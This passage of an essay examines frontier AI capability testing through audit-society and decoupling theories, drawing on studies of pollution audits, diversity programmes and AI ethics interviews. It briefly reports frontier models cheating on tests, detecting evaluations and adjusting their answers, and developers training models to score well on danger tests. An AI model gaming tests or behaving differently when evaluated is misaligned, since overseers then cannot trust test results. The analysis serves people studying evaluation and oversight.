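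Other critics accept the trend but dispute its cause. Humphrey and Owen proposed that Power had really discovered a "performance measurement society", in which audits are a side effect of managers' demand for figures to manage with. Power conceded that he had probably overstated the role of financial auditing. The dispute is relevant to frontier AI because companies have their own commercial reasons to measure their models' capabilities and would continue to do so without outside demand.

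The theory also fits some countries better than others. New Zealand's national audit office helped make public services auditable, but it also challenged the Treasury's managerial reforms, and successive heads of the office warned that democratic accountability was suffering.

In her most pointed criticism, Maltby hears "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable" in the protests of academics, doctors and civil servants. Employees, creditors and investors might want audits that work, but they hardly appear in Power's account. Maltby points to a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that found lethal dangers to Nike's workers in Vietnam. The public learned of the findings only because somebody leaked the report.

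In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds to three of his critics' complaints: that he focused on Britain, picked cases to suit his thesis, and never explained the mechanism by which the effects of auditing persist and change. He answers all three with a model from *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019). The model is about the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor trace a reported figure back to its source. According to the model, people who repeatedly produce such records learn to see their work through them. Even when they know the figures are crude, they come to treat them as facts and start keeping similar records where no rule requires it.

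The model gives the theory the mechanism it lacked, but it cannot by itself correct a biased choice of cases. It also changed Power's view of auditing. He used to describe mainly the damage it does, but he now describes trade-offs, because records can make a value such as diversity or sustainability visible inside an organisation and give people a practical way to pursue it.

### Testing the model and checking the company

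A dangerous-capability test is first-order testing because the testers examine the model itself. This is close to the direct inspection that Power said audits had displaced. Frontier testing is therefore the part of AI safety work that fits his theory worst, although some critics call it an audit ritual.

An audit of whether a company follows its safety framework, by contrast, is control of control. Transluce's review of OpenAI's own tests is also control of control, as is an outside review of Anthropic's risk report to the extent that the reviewers rely on evidence Anthropic gathered. Power's mechanisms apply unevenly to the two activities.

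| Mechanism | Capability test of a model | Audit of whether a company follows its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Control of control | Absent, because testers examine the model. | Present by definition, because auditors examine the company's tests, records and decisions. |
| Making things auditable | Partly present. Testers turn a danger into tasks they can score, and may neglect dangers for which they have no task. | Strong. A company has reason to prefer promises that it can easily document. |
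| Expectations gap | Strong. "Did not cross the threshold" sounds like "safe". | Strong. A company can follow a weak framework perfectly. |
| Disclosure that pacifies | Present in a different form. A system card contains far more than an audit opinion, but few readers can judge it. | Likely if auditors publish a brief verdict and keep the details private. |
| Comfort in place of critique | Weaker. Testers can gain standing by finding dangers. | Stronger. Auditors need the company's cooperation and rarely have a dramatic discovery to announce. |
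| Failure leads to more checking | Possible, though new tests may examine the model better than the old ones did. | Likely, with each failure a reason to add another layer of review. |

The entries on comfort are the most open to argument. The UK AI Security Institute's report that all five frontier models cheated on its tasks was not comforting, and testers have strong professional reasons to publish such results. But they also need access to the next model, so testers who depend on a company's goodwill are under pressure to reassure as well. Power's theory describes only the pressure to reassure.

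"Making things auditable" also works a little differently in a capability test. In Power's cases, an organisation changes itself so that auditors have something to check, whereas in frontier testing people redefine the danger by choosing a proxy for it. A score on biology problems, for example, is much easier to discuss than a pandemic. With their three assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart try to state what would have to be true for such a proxy to work.

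If Power is right, AI testers should gradually shift from checking models to checking procedures, as financial auditors did when companies grew too large for them to examine every transaction. AI testers now face a similar problem because direct tests are becoming more expensive and less informative. Anthropic has already moved from fixed test results towards a broader argument about risk, and its reviewers have to ask how the company produced its evidence.

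Reviewing test procedures can make tests of models more informative. Until someone has checked how hard the testers tried to make a model succeed at a dangerous task, its failure is weak evidence that it can't do the task. Such a check is control of control, and it seems well worth having. Power's complaint would apply if reviews of procedure started to replace tests of models.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 partly resembles that of BCCI. Within two months, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outsiders deeper access, though the timing does not prove that the break-in caused these promises. OpenAI also paused part of its training, so the response was not limited to more checking.

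Amodei compared embedded assessors to supervisors inside banks. These assessors work close to the people they check, as in Power's second style of accountability, and may learn a great deal. But unless a contract or law requires them to pass on bad news, they are in much the same position as BCCI's auditors were before the bank closed.

Power called his original theory "analog" in *Theorizing the economy of traces*, and in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (Power, 2022) he asked how to adapt it now that the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring. In *Auditability in the digital age*, Power (2026) warns that auditors who use algorithms to check a client's algorithms may lose their independent source of evidence, while the client's algorithms remain beyond human understanding. Power is writing about auditors in general, but AI developers face the same problem when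 they use one model to grade another. If the two models share a blind spot, the grade will not reveal it, and an outside auditor who checks only that the company followed its grading procedure will miss it too.

### When test scores guide development

Colonisation could begin at a frontier AI company much as it did in universities. Researchers might choose projects to improve a number in the next system card, and neglect dangers that no published test covers. Strathern described the general problem in a 1997 article about university audits: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI researchers know this as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

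Colonisation could go further in AI than in universities because developers can train the model itself on the measure. An academic has to notice an incentive and decide to respond to it, whereas training adjusts a model towards whatever earns a high score, including shortcuts that nobody intended or noticed.

A company's incentives can distort a score in either direction. A company that wants a low score for biological danger might train its model to refuse the kinds of question that appear in the tests. If the model still has the knowledge and a user can get at it by rewording the question, the score has fallen further than the danger has. In computer security, customers will pay for a model that is good at finding software flaws, so developers have a commercial reason to raise some of the scores that testers use to measure danger. A model that has practised on very similar problems may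 do better on the test than against a real target, and the test would then overstate the threat.

Developers can also use test scores properly, for example by training a model to stop helping people make pathogens after a test shows that it will. To tell this apart from colonisation, evaluators can give the model new tests of the same danger that its developers have never seen. If the improvement carries over, the training has probably made the model safer, but if it appears only on the familiar tests, the developer has mainly made the model better at those tests. Somebody outside the company has to write the new tests, keep them secret and keep writing more, since each one loses some of its value once developers have seen it.

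## The theory that formal procedure separates from practice

Power took the idea of decoupling from two Stanford sociologists, John Meyer and Brian Rowan. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures, such as rules and departments, because the people around them expect it. Most theorists in the 1970s assumed that organisations create these structures to coordinate complicated work. But the paper pointed out that researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding that people often broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. Coordination therefore didn't explain why organisations had so much formal structure.

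### Structures that everyone expects

Meyer and Rowan call these expectations "myths". By this they mean shared beliefs, which may well be true, that some procedure is the proper way to reach a goal. People hold these beliefs without asking for evidence that the procedure works.

One of their examples is a company that employs economists. Even if nobody reads or believes the economists' forecasts, having them reassures investors, and if a plan fails, the managers can show that they planned prudently. Similarly, a safety rule such as a "No Smoking" sign helps protect a company against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. The company gains real support and legal protection from having the structure, regardless of what the structure achieves.

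Dangerous-capability testing may be becoming a structure of this kind. Since the Seoul pledges of 2024, a leading developer without a safety framework would have to explain why it has none. Meyer and Rowan would expect the frameworks to resemble one another more than the practices behind them do. Most frameworks do share the same if-then form, although companies also copy one another's good ideas, which could explain the similarity.

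### Good faith in place of inspection

The formal structures that outsiders expect of an organisation often interfere with its work. A government's curriculum may not suit the students in a particular classroom, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. An organisation that refuses to conform loses support, one that admits its rules don't match its work loses legitimacy, and one that promises reform concedes that its present arrangements are bad. Meyer and Rowan argue that the stable solution is to keep both the formal structure and the work but separate them.

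Managers keep formal procedure separate from practice by handing the work to professionals and leaving them alone. They also keep goals vague and avoid collecting figures on results, so a hospital reports how many patients it treated but not how many it cured. Inspection becomes a formality, and employees sort out practical problems among themselves.

The arrangement depends on good faith. Managers assume that teachers are teaching, and the agencies that accredit a school accept its credentials at face value. Closer inspection would suggest distrust and might turn up something embarrassing, so managers and outsiders both avoid it. Meyer and Rowan insist that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". Employees who feel trusted may work hard to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society better or worse.

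Decoupling can therefore happen without anyone intending it, although it may be deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where nobody coordinated the response across the company, a gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or could emerge unplanned.

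Meyer and Rowan expected some organisations to decouple more than others. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a car maker has to control production closely. It is much harder to show that a school has produced a defective graduate, and schools depend more on confidence. A frontier AI company resembles both. Its customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but they can't tell whether the company has made a catastrophe less likely. Under this theory, we would expect the same company to control its product tightly and its safety commitments more loosely.

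Capability testing fits the theory awkwardly because the procedure companies are expected to adopt is itself an inspection, and Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations try to avoid inspection. Meyer and Rowan do allow for ritual inspections, and a ritual test might have a vague pass mark and no effect on what the company does. But a company that publishes evidence that its model could help someone make a biological weapon is producing information that the theory expects it to avoid. Such reports count against the 1977 version of the theory, unless companies publish them and then carry on as before.

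### Does testing leave the core work alone?

Meyer and Rowan assume that organisations shield their core work from the procedures they adopt for show. In a school, the core work is teaching, and the head teacher stays out of the classroom. In a frontier AI company, the core work is training models, so the equivalent would be a safety team whose reports the training team ignores.

This separation poorly describes how capability testing works inside a company. Testers need access to the model, sometimes in an unfinished version, and help with elicitation from people who know it well, so they often work beside the people who train it. The two groups also want many of the same measurements, such as how well a model finds software flaws.

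Sitting close together doesn't give the testers any authority, though. They may know a model well and still have no say over its release date. The company then shields its schedule from the testers, and policy separates from practice after the test, when the company decides what to do. Anyone looking for decoupling should find out when the testers received the model, who could overrule them and what happened after their last bad result. Evidence of danger did affect the core work at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company paused part of its training.

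Testers who work closely with the trainers, under the same deadlines and managers and perhaps owning company stock, may come to read a borderline result as the trainers do. That would be closer to Power's colonisation than to decoupling. The shielded core better describes what outside evaluators face, since their access is brief and limited.

### Keeping the promise and missing the goal

For decades, researchers who followed Meyer and Rowan mostly looked for organisations that ignored their own policies. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this focus had hidden a more common and more serious problem, means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out a policy that does little to achieve its goal. They distinguish this from policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out.

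Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell expect means-ends decoupling to spread because of the same demands for accountability that interested Power. Outsiders now press organisations to do what they have announced, and on more subjects, from protecting nature to keeping up employees' morale, so ignoring a published policy has become risky. But checking that an organisation ran a programme is usually easier than checking that the programme worked, so an organisation under pressure can satisfy its critics by running one.

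Likewise, an auditor can establish whether an AI company ran the tests it promised in its safety framework, but would struggle to establish whether those tests made a pandemic less likely. Closer auditing could therefore end policy-practice decoupling at AI companies without reducing means-ends decoupling.

Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their main goals. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its policy are consistent with perpetual reform. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) takes the point about complexity further and hypothesises that an organisation may lose some control over AI as legal, ethics, security and audit staff each gain some authority over it. But a second reviewer who can stop a release surely adds control, so the number of layers of review probably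 matters less than whether anyone in them can act.

### What a pass is worth

A company can keep every promise and still leave a good deal of risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20 per cent of new models are dangerous in some particular way, and that a test catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If a company tests 1,000 new models, the results are as follows.

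| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not dangerous | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 models that pass, 80 are dangerous, which is 10 per cent. The same calculation in symbols is

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10

A pass lowers the risk that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. That is useful, because a company that holds back every flagged model will release 80 dangerous models instead of 200. But most people who hear that a model has passed its safety test would not guess that one in ten such models is dangerous. An auditor who checked only whether the company had run the test would find nothing wrong.

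Now suppose that the company secretly skips half the tests and counts the untested models as passes. Of the 900 models that pass, 140 would be dangerous, or about 16 per cent. Forcing the company to run every test would lower that share to 10 per cent. Improving the test so that it caught 90 per cent of dangerous models would then lower it to below 3 per cent. With these numbers, improving the test lowers the risk more than enforcing compliance does, though a company needs both.

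A pass can also become weaker evidence of safety without anyone breaking a promise. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), frontier models can detect with up to 80 per cent accuracy when they are being evaluated, and they adjust their answers. If dangerous models hid their abilities so well that the test caught only 30 per cent of them, a model that passed would still have about a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the test caught only 10 per cent of dangerous models, the same share as it wrongly flags among harmless ones, a pass would provide no evidence of safety.

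The models may also become more dangerous. If 40 per cent of the next generation were dangerous, about 23 per cent of the models that passed the original test would be dangerous. That is higher than the risk from an untested model of the previous generation, yet the company could truthfully report that its model had passed the same test.

Whether the original test is a case of means-ends decoupling depends on its goal. The test works moderately well if the goal is to reduce risk, but if the goal is to show that a model is safe enough to release, a 10 per cent chance of severe danger is probably far too high. If a framework never states how much risk is acceptable, it is impossible to tell whether its test is decoupled from its goal.

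### Rules that are easy to check

Wijen (2014) argues in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that writing stricter rules and enforcing them can make their goal harder to reach. Wijen studied voluntary sustainability standards, such as those for fair-trade coffee and sustainably caught fish. Their effects are hard to trace, and research has found everything from clear benefits to no benefit, or even harm.

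The people who run a standard need concrete, uniform rules, because otherwise members will claim the label without changing anything. But uniform rules fit badly when causes interact in complex ways and local conditions differ. Fairtrade's outright ban on child labour is fairly easy to understand and monitor, but a farm that complies fully might leave its children worse off. Wijen cites critics of Fairtrade who heard from many small farmers that enforcing the ban could reduce their families' income, and with it their children's chances of going to school.

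AI companies face the same trade-off. A fixed list of tests and pass marks would be easy to audit but soon out of date. Anthropic's looser approach lets its staff respond as the dangers change, but gives an auditor less to check. Wijen doesn't think anyone can avoid the trade-off completely. The remedies Wijen suggests include combining a few universal principles with more specific rules for different settings, and choosing and training members so that they come to share the goal. In frontier testing, a universal principle might be that an outsider sees every result before release, while the testers remain free to change the tests.

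Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to using the term "decoupling" for policies that people carry out but that don't work. Meyer and Rowan were explaining how an organisation keeps its legitimacy while ignoring its own policies. Haack and Schoeneborn see ineffectiveness as a separate, technical problem, and argue that giving both problems one name confuses them.

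Much of their argument is about keeping sociological traditions apart, but it also applies to AI safety tests. To show that a test is ceremonial, a critic would need evidence that the company kept using it for the benefit of having a test, even after learning that it didn't work. A weak test is no more evidence of ceremony than a failed drug trial is.

### Offices that stand for compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, asked what happens when organizations adopt the expected structure in response to a legal duty. The American Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it, according to *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant and how to measure it.

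Edelman argued in 1992 that employers responded to equal-opportunity law by creating visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and written policies. The law encouraged this because it was ambiguous, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. An office showed that the employer was paying attention to the law, whether or not hiring changed. This symbolic compliance is more durable than quietly breaking a rule because the employer has something to show when questioned.

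Safety frameworks contain terms that are just as open to interpretation. OpenAI, for example, decides for itself when safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced a risk. A safety committee and a long report are visible evidence of effort even if the company sets that standard too low. Edelman later argued that courts can come to treat employers' own procedures as proof of compliance, a process called legal endogeneity. Safety committees and reports may therefore matter more as laws begin to require frameworks.

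Edelman thought these offices could become more than empty symbols. The staff of an equal-opportunity office may become a group inside the organisation that pushes for its official goals. Likewise, a company might hire capability testers mainly to impress legislators, but the testers may be determined to find dangers and dislike seeing those dangers ignored.

### Ceremonies that become real

Sociologists call it recoupling when a procedure that had little connection with the work begins to govern it. In an entry on Encyclopedia.pub, Cleckner and Hallett describe this as myths becoming "incarnate" and warn that it can cause conflict. For example, an employer that starts to take its diversity policy seriously may anger established employees who think the policy is unfair and disappoint the people it should help, who think it is inadequate.

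A quarrel over testing inside an AI company may therefore be an encouraging sign, since people seldom fight over a formality. But employees also protest when they think a procedure is a sham, so the subject of the quarrel matters more than its intensity. A training team's complaints about delays are evidence that testing has begun to constrain the team, while testers' complaints that nobody reads their reports are evidence that it has not.

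Public promises can also bring practice closer to policy. Haack and Schoeneborn describe managers who answer suspicion about their company by announcing higher aims. The managers may only want to protect the company's reputation, but they have given critics a standard to hold them to, and may become "morally entrapped". Decoupling would then be a stage on the way to real compliance. Haack and Schoeneborn even suggest that an initially empty policy can be how a company reaches the goal.

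The recent record of AI companies gives this idea mixed support. Because Altman made his pledge in public, researchers could complain that OpenAI's embedded assessments fell short of it. But Anthropic's public commitment to pause did not bind the company, because it rewrote the policy. A promise constrains a company only if rewriting it would hurt the company more than keeping it.

Ceremonial procedures can later come to shape practice, so assessing a company only once may mislead. An early framework with vague thresholds and weak tests could remain a façade or develop into something better, and the difference should show over a few years. If the framework is starting to shape practice, the company should improve its tests when researchers find faults in them, and the results should start to affect decisions that cost the company money.

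### What each theory predicts

The table shows what the theories imply for frontier testing. The entries are inferences, since Wagner, Power and the early decoupling theorists wrote about other subjects. Where Meyer and Rowan's version of decoupling differs from Bromley and Powell's, the table gives both.

The third question, about decisions, best distinguishes the theories from the simpler explanation that companies are sincere and the science is young. The first question is the most useful for telling the two versions of decoupling apart. The last question bears mainly on ethics-washing, because only that theory depends on voluntary measures keeping binding rules away.

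| Question | Ethics-washing | Audit society | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies run the tests they promise? | Yes, if the tests are cheap or outsiders are watching. Companies drop tests that threaten a release. | Yes, and they document them thoroughly. | Meyer and Rowan: often only as a formality. Bromley and Powell: mostly yes. |
| Do the tests track danger? | Only where that suits the company, which prefers tests with convenient results. | Less over time, as testers favour what they can easily score and record. | Weakly. Few people have a reason to find out how weakly. |
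| Do results change decisions? | Only when the change is cheap or good for business. | They change procedures and paperwork more than releases. Developers may also train models to improve their scores. | Meyer and Rowan: rarely. Bromley and Powell: yes, when the policy requires it, but with little effect on the danger. |
| Do reports reassure people? | Yes, especially legislators. Alarming reports appear when they advertise a product. | Yes. The fact that someone checked reassures people more than the findings do. | Yes, for as long as outsiders assume good faith and don't look closely. |
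| Does failure bring more checking? | It brings new promises, which weaken once attention moves on. | Yes. People blame a particular test or tester and add another layer of review. | Meyer and Rowan: companies display confidence and resist inspection. Bromley and Powell: yes, through constant reform. |
| Does voluntary testing displace law? | Yes. Legislators delay or weaken binding rules because companies appear to be acting. | Not necessarily. Governments may make the checks compulsory. | Not necessarily. Laws may adopt the companies' procedures without making them more effective. |

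## What experiments and interviews in other organisations show

It is hard to tell whether frontier testing has become a ritual, because nobody knows how dangerous the models are and so nobody can say how accurate the test results are. In some other fields, researchers could take their own measurements and compare them with what auditors reported. The best evidence of this kind comes from factories in India.

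### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state. Since 1996 Gujarat had required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to both the factory and the regulator.

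The system had many formal safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for filing a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

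The experiment covered all 473 factories in two regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers chose about half of them at random, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

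Under the old terms, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a perfect one. The new terms cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely their readings vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They also faced the harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, which the regulator reserved for factories far above the limit.

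Some auditing firms worked under both sets of terms at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more honestly under the new terms, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors or persuading the existing ones to care more about pollution. Power's claim that auditing depends on auditors not finding too many problems held in Gujarat only while the factories chose and paid the auditors.

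The Gujarat audits also fit Power's theory badly because they comforted nobody involved. The regulator considered them useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the requirement abolished, complaining that the regulator never followed up the reports. Factories kept buying audits because they risked closure if they submitted none. Legal compulsion alone can apparently keep a ritual going for years, even if nobody believes in it.

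Because every factory in the new system got the whole package, the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Re-checks do little if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. They found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the bonus for accuracy helped by itself. They also warned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries.

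### Offices, training and promises to self-police

Evidence about companies' own programmes is usually weaker, because companies choose which programmes to adopt. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002 to see which diversity programmes came before a rise in the share of women and black people in management. They combined employers' annual reports to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven kinds of programme. They compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between workplaces, such as their industry, could not distort the results.

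The broadest gains followed when employers made somebody responsible for diversity, by writing a plan with yearly goals, setting up a committee or appointing full-time staff. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Employers that only trained managers to recognise their biases or graded them on diversity saw no gains. In 2002, 39 per cent of the workplaces offered diversity training, but only 11 per cent had dedicated staff. Meyer and Rowan would have expected a weak programme to spread if people considered it proper, though training is also easier to arrange than a new department.

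These results support Edelman's view that equal-opportunity offices can become more than empty symbols. In Kalev and colleagues' data, very similar structures came before real change and made other programmes, including training, more effective. Such structures may work better when their staff have power. Federal rules required government contractors to give the person in charge "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". Kim, Kalev and Dobbin later argued that diversity task forces work because they involve managers in finding solutions, and that programmes that treat managers as the problem do not work.

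The comparison over time is weakened by the possibility that a new chief executive who cared about diversity caused both the diversity manager's appointment and the promotions. The federal reports also put nearly all managers into one category, so the gains may have been mostly in the lower ranks of management. Still, the findings suggest that an AI company would do better to make a particular person responsible for acting on test results than to give every engineer a course on catastrophic risk.

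In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement.

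The findings give some support to both sides of the argument about ethics-washing. Companies did keep voluntary promises, which a cynic would not expect, but they kept them best when regulators were monitoring them. Frontier AI companies have made many such promises but face much less inspection.

### An audit law that employers could decide did not apply

In 2023 New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools. Employers that use one must commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias and publish the results. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check whether 391 employers had published audits. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to job applicants.

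Nobody outside the companies can tell whether these numbers reflect mass disobedience. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may have broken the law, decided that it was exempt or never used such a tool. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found passed a common rule-of-thumb test for discrimination, as one would expect if employers with bad results found reasons not to publish.

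The problem was milder in Gujarat, where between a quarter and a third of the factories submitted no audit in the first year, some because they denied that the rule covered them. The new terms did not noticeably change this. A frontier AI company has even more discretion than a New York employer, because it writes its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

A law can also leave open how to do the audit. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, compare two laws on online platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Both require platforms to assess the risks of their algorithms, but neither prescribes a method. Someone assessing a platform's effect on democracy therefore lacks the legal limits and standard measurements that auditors in Gujarat had for each pollutant. Terzis and colleagues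 warn that traditional auditing firms may fill the gap with their own standard routines and displace more ambitious research. Power would expect the same, but so far this is a forecast based on the laws and the firms' plans.

### What staff inside technology companies describe

Interviews with people who work on AI ethics help explain how a company can carry out a check and then ignore it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Interviewees generally found colleagues friendly and willing to help until a recommendation threatened a launch date. One said the typical reply was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

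Companies also rewarded staff for results they could count, such as revenue or monthly users, and harms that did not happen are hard to count. A former intern had to look for evidence that harm connected with the company's platform would cost more than preventing it, and never saw any strong enough. The intern also had three bosses in three months. Such frequent reorganisations cut ethics staff off from the colleagues whose cooperation they needed.

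People can sincerely support a goal while their deadlines and bonuses push them towards another. The ethics staff may also have been more isolated than they realised. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they knew of an AI ethics team at their own company. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team, though this is a tiny sample.

A few interviewees worked at companies that required reviews at the start of a project, and they mostly liked the reviews. At companies without them, engineers often wanted a clear rule. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, they asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could say. Capability thresholds are partly an attempt to answer the same question in advance for dangerous models. An engineer with a threshold at least knows when to stop and ask somebody, even if the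 threshold is set at the wrong level.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviewees had far more control over finding problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, may mean removing a feature or delaying a launch. One applied scientist, brought in three months before a major launch, recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. If frontier companies work the same way, capability testing could expand a great deal without changing many releases.

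Ethics staff did win some arguments. When one team wanted to restrict certain sensitive uses of a new generative AI product, the product team kept the feature but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. The law was the strongest argument, and one interviewee said a single lawyer citing a legal requirement could override any amount of executive disagreement. But relying on the law led some teams to move most of their effort into legal compliance, which left little for problems no law covered, such as explaining a model's decisions to the people it affects.

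Even employees could have trouble getting access to the products they were supposed to test. One interviewee could not connect to a version that behaved like the one customers would use, and had to write software to collect the product's answers from outside. Moving testers inside a company therefore does not guarantee that they can test what customers will use.

Ethics staff in both studies thought that product managers, who plan a product and oversee its launch, held the power. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* and found that they tend to think it lies higher up. They said they applied standards set by senior managers, and some assumed that another team had already dealt with the risks. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. Meyer and Rowan described outsiders taking a school's credentials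 on good faith. Here, departments within one company take each other's work on good faith, and each can feel reassured by a check that no department has made.

Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in jobs related to product management. About 47 per cent had taken steps to protect data privacy, but only 14 per cent had tried to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, known as adversarial testing or red teaming. People whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done this testing.

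The figure of 14.4 is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of chances. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose that 5 per cent of people without a policy had done adversarial testing. Their odds would be 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.4 gives odds of about 0.76 for people with a policy, which is a chance of 0.76 / 1.76, or 43 per cent. They would be between eight and nine times as likely to have done the testing, which is still a large difference.

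A company that takes risk seriously will probably both have a policy and do the testing, so the survey doesn't show that writing a policy causes people to test. The same respondents also reported on both. Only a fifth of them worked in information technology, and some only used generative AI at work. Google funded the research, but Smith and colleagues suggest that companies may need outside pressure to change their incentives.

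### Red teams that were not supposed to win

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*. They did red teaming or closely related work on generative AI, some at companies and others at universities or on government projects. Their work resembled capability testing more than that of the other interviewees did. Much of it dealt with harmful content, such as false information and pornography, and more than half of the 17 had less than a year's experience.

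Ren and colleagues say that resistance, mediocrity and inertia weakened the work. Resistance was common because testing usually came after the product was built, when a serious finding would be expensive. One red team tested AI software for weather forecasting and generated fake disaster warnings, which managers thought might be useful for social media promotion. The team then broke into the underlying system, paused some of its sensors and found a flaw that the defenders could not repair. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," a tester said, meaning the defenders. Leicht's point about frightening results applies here on a small scale, because the managers welcomed an alarming result as long as it was good publicity and cost nothing to fix.

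Mediocrity meant doing only what a regulator would notice. One tester received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether the system would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce firm said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would probably leave that one alone. If legal penalties meant to strengthen testing fall only on the worst offender, they give every other firm a reason to be just slightly better than that offender.

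Testers who worked closely with the model's developers knew their training methods, so they tended to look for faults where the developers already expected them. Working this closely can make testers less inventive, even if it never makes them more lenient. But it also helps them draw out what the model can do, so a company probably needs some testers who know its methods well and some who do not.

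The testers often had little standing in their organisations. In one government project, six junior testers faced a defending team of seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A manager can easily overrule people in that position without disputing their findings.

### What might carry over to frontier testing

The Gujarat experiment can identify a cause because the researchers assigned the new terms at random and measured pollution independently. Interviews are good at showing how a finding gets lost between the test and the launch, but they cannot show how often a problem occurs or whether removing it would help. They may also overrepresent people with a grievance, or miss those who are not free to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements.

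Few if any of the interviewees tested frontier models for catastrophic dangers, and executives may take warnings about those dangers more or less seriously. They may listen more carefully to a warning about a biological weapon than to one about unfair search results, because a catastrophe would ruin their company too. But a catastrophe is easier to dismiss as speculation, because it usually hasn't happened yet, while unfairness is often visible among a product's existing users.

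Random assignment and payment from a common pool would be fairly simple to copy. AI companies could pay into a fund that an outside body uses to hire evaluators and assign them to models. But the Gujarat scheme drew on dozens of auditing firms and had more volunteers than it needed. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, so the same evaluators would repeatedly test the same companies' models. They would also still depend on those companies for access, whoever paid them.

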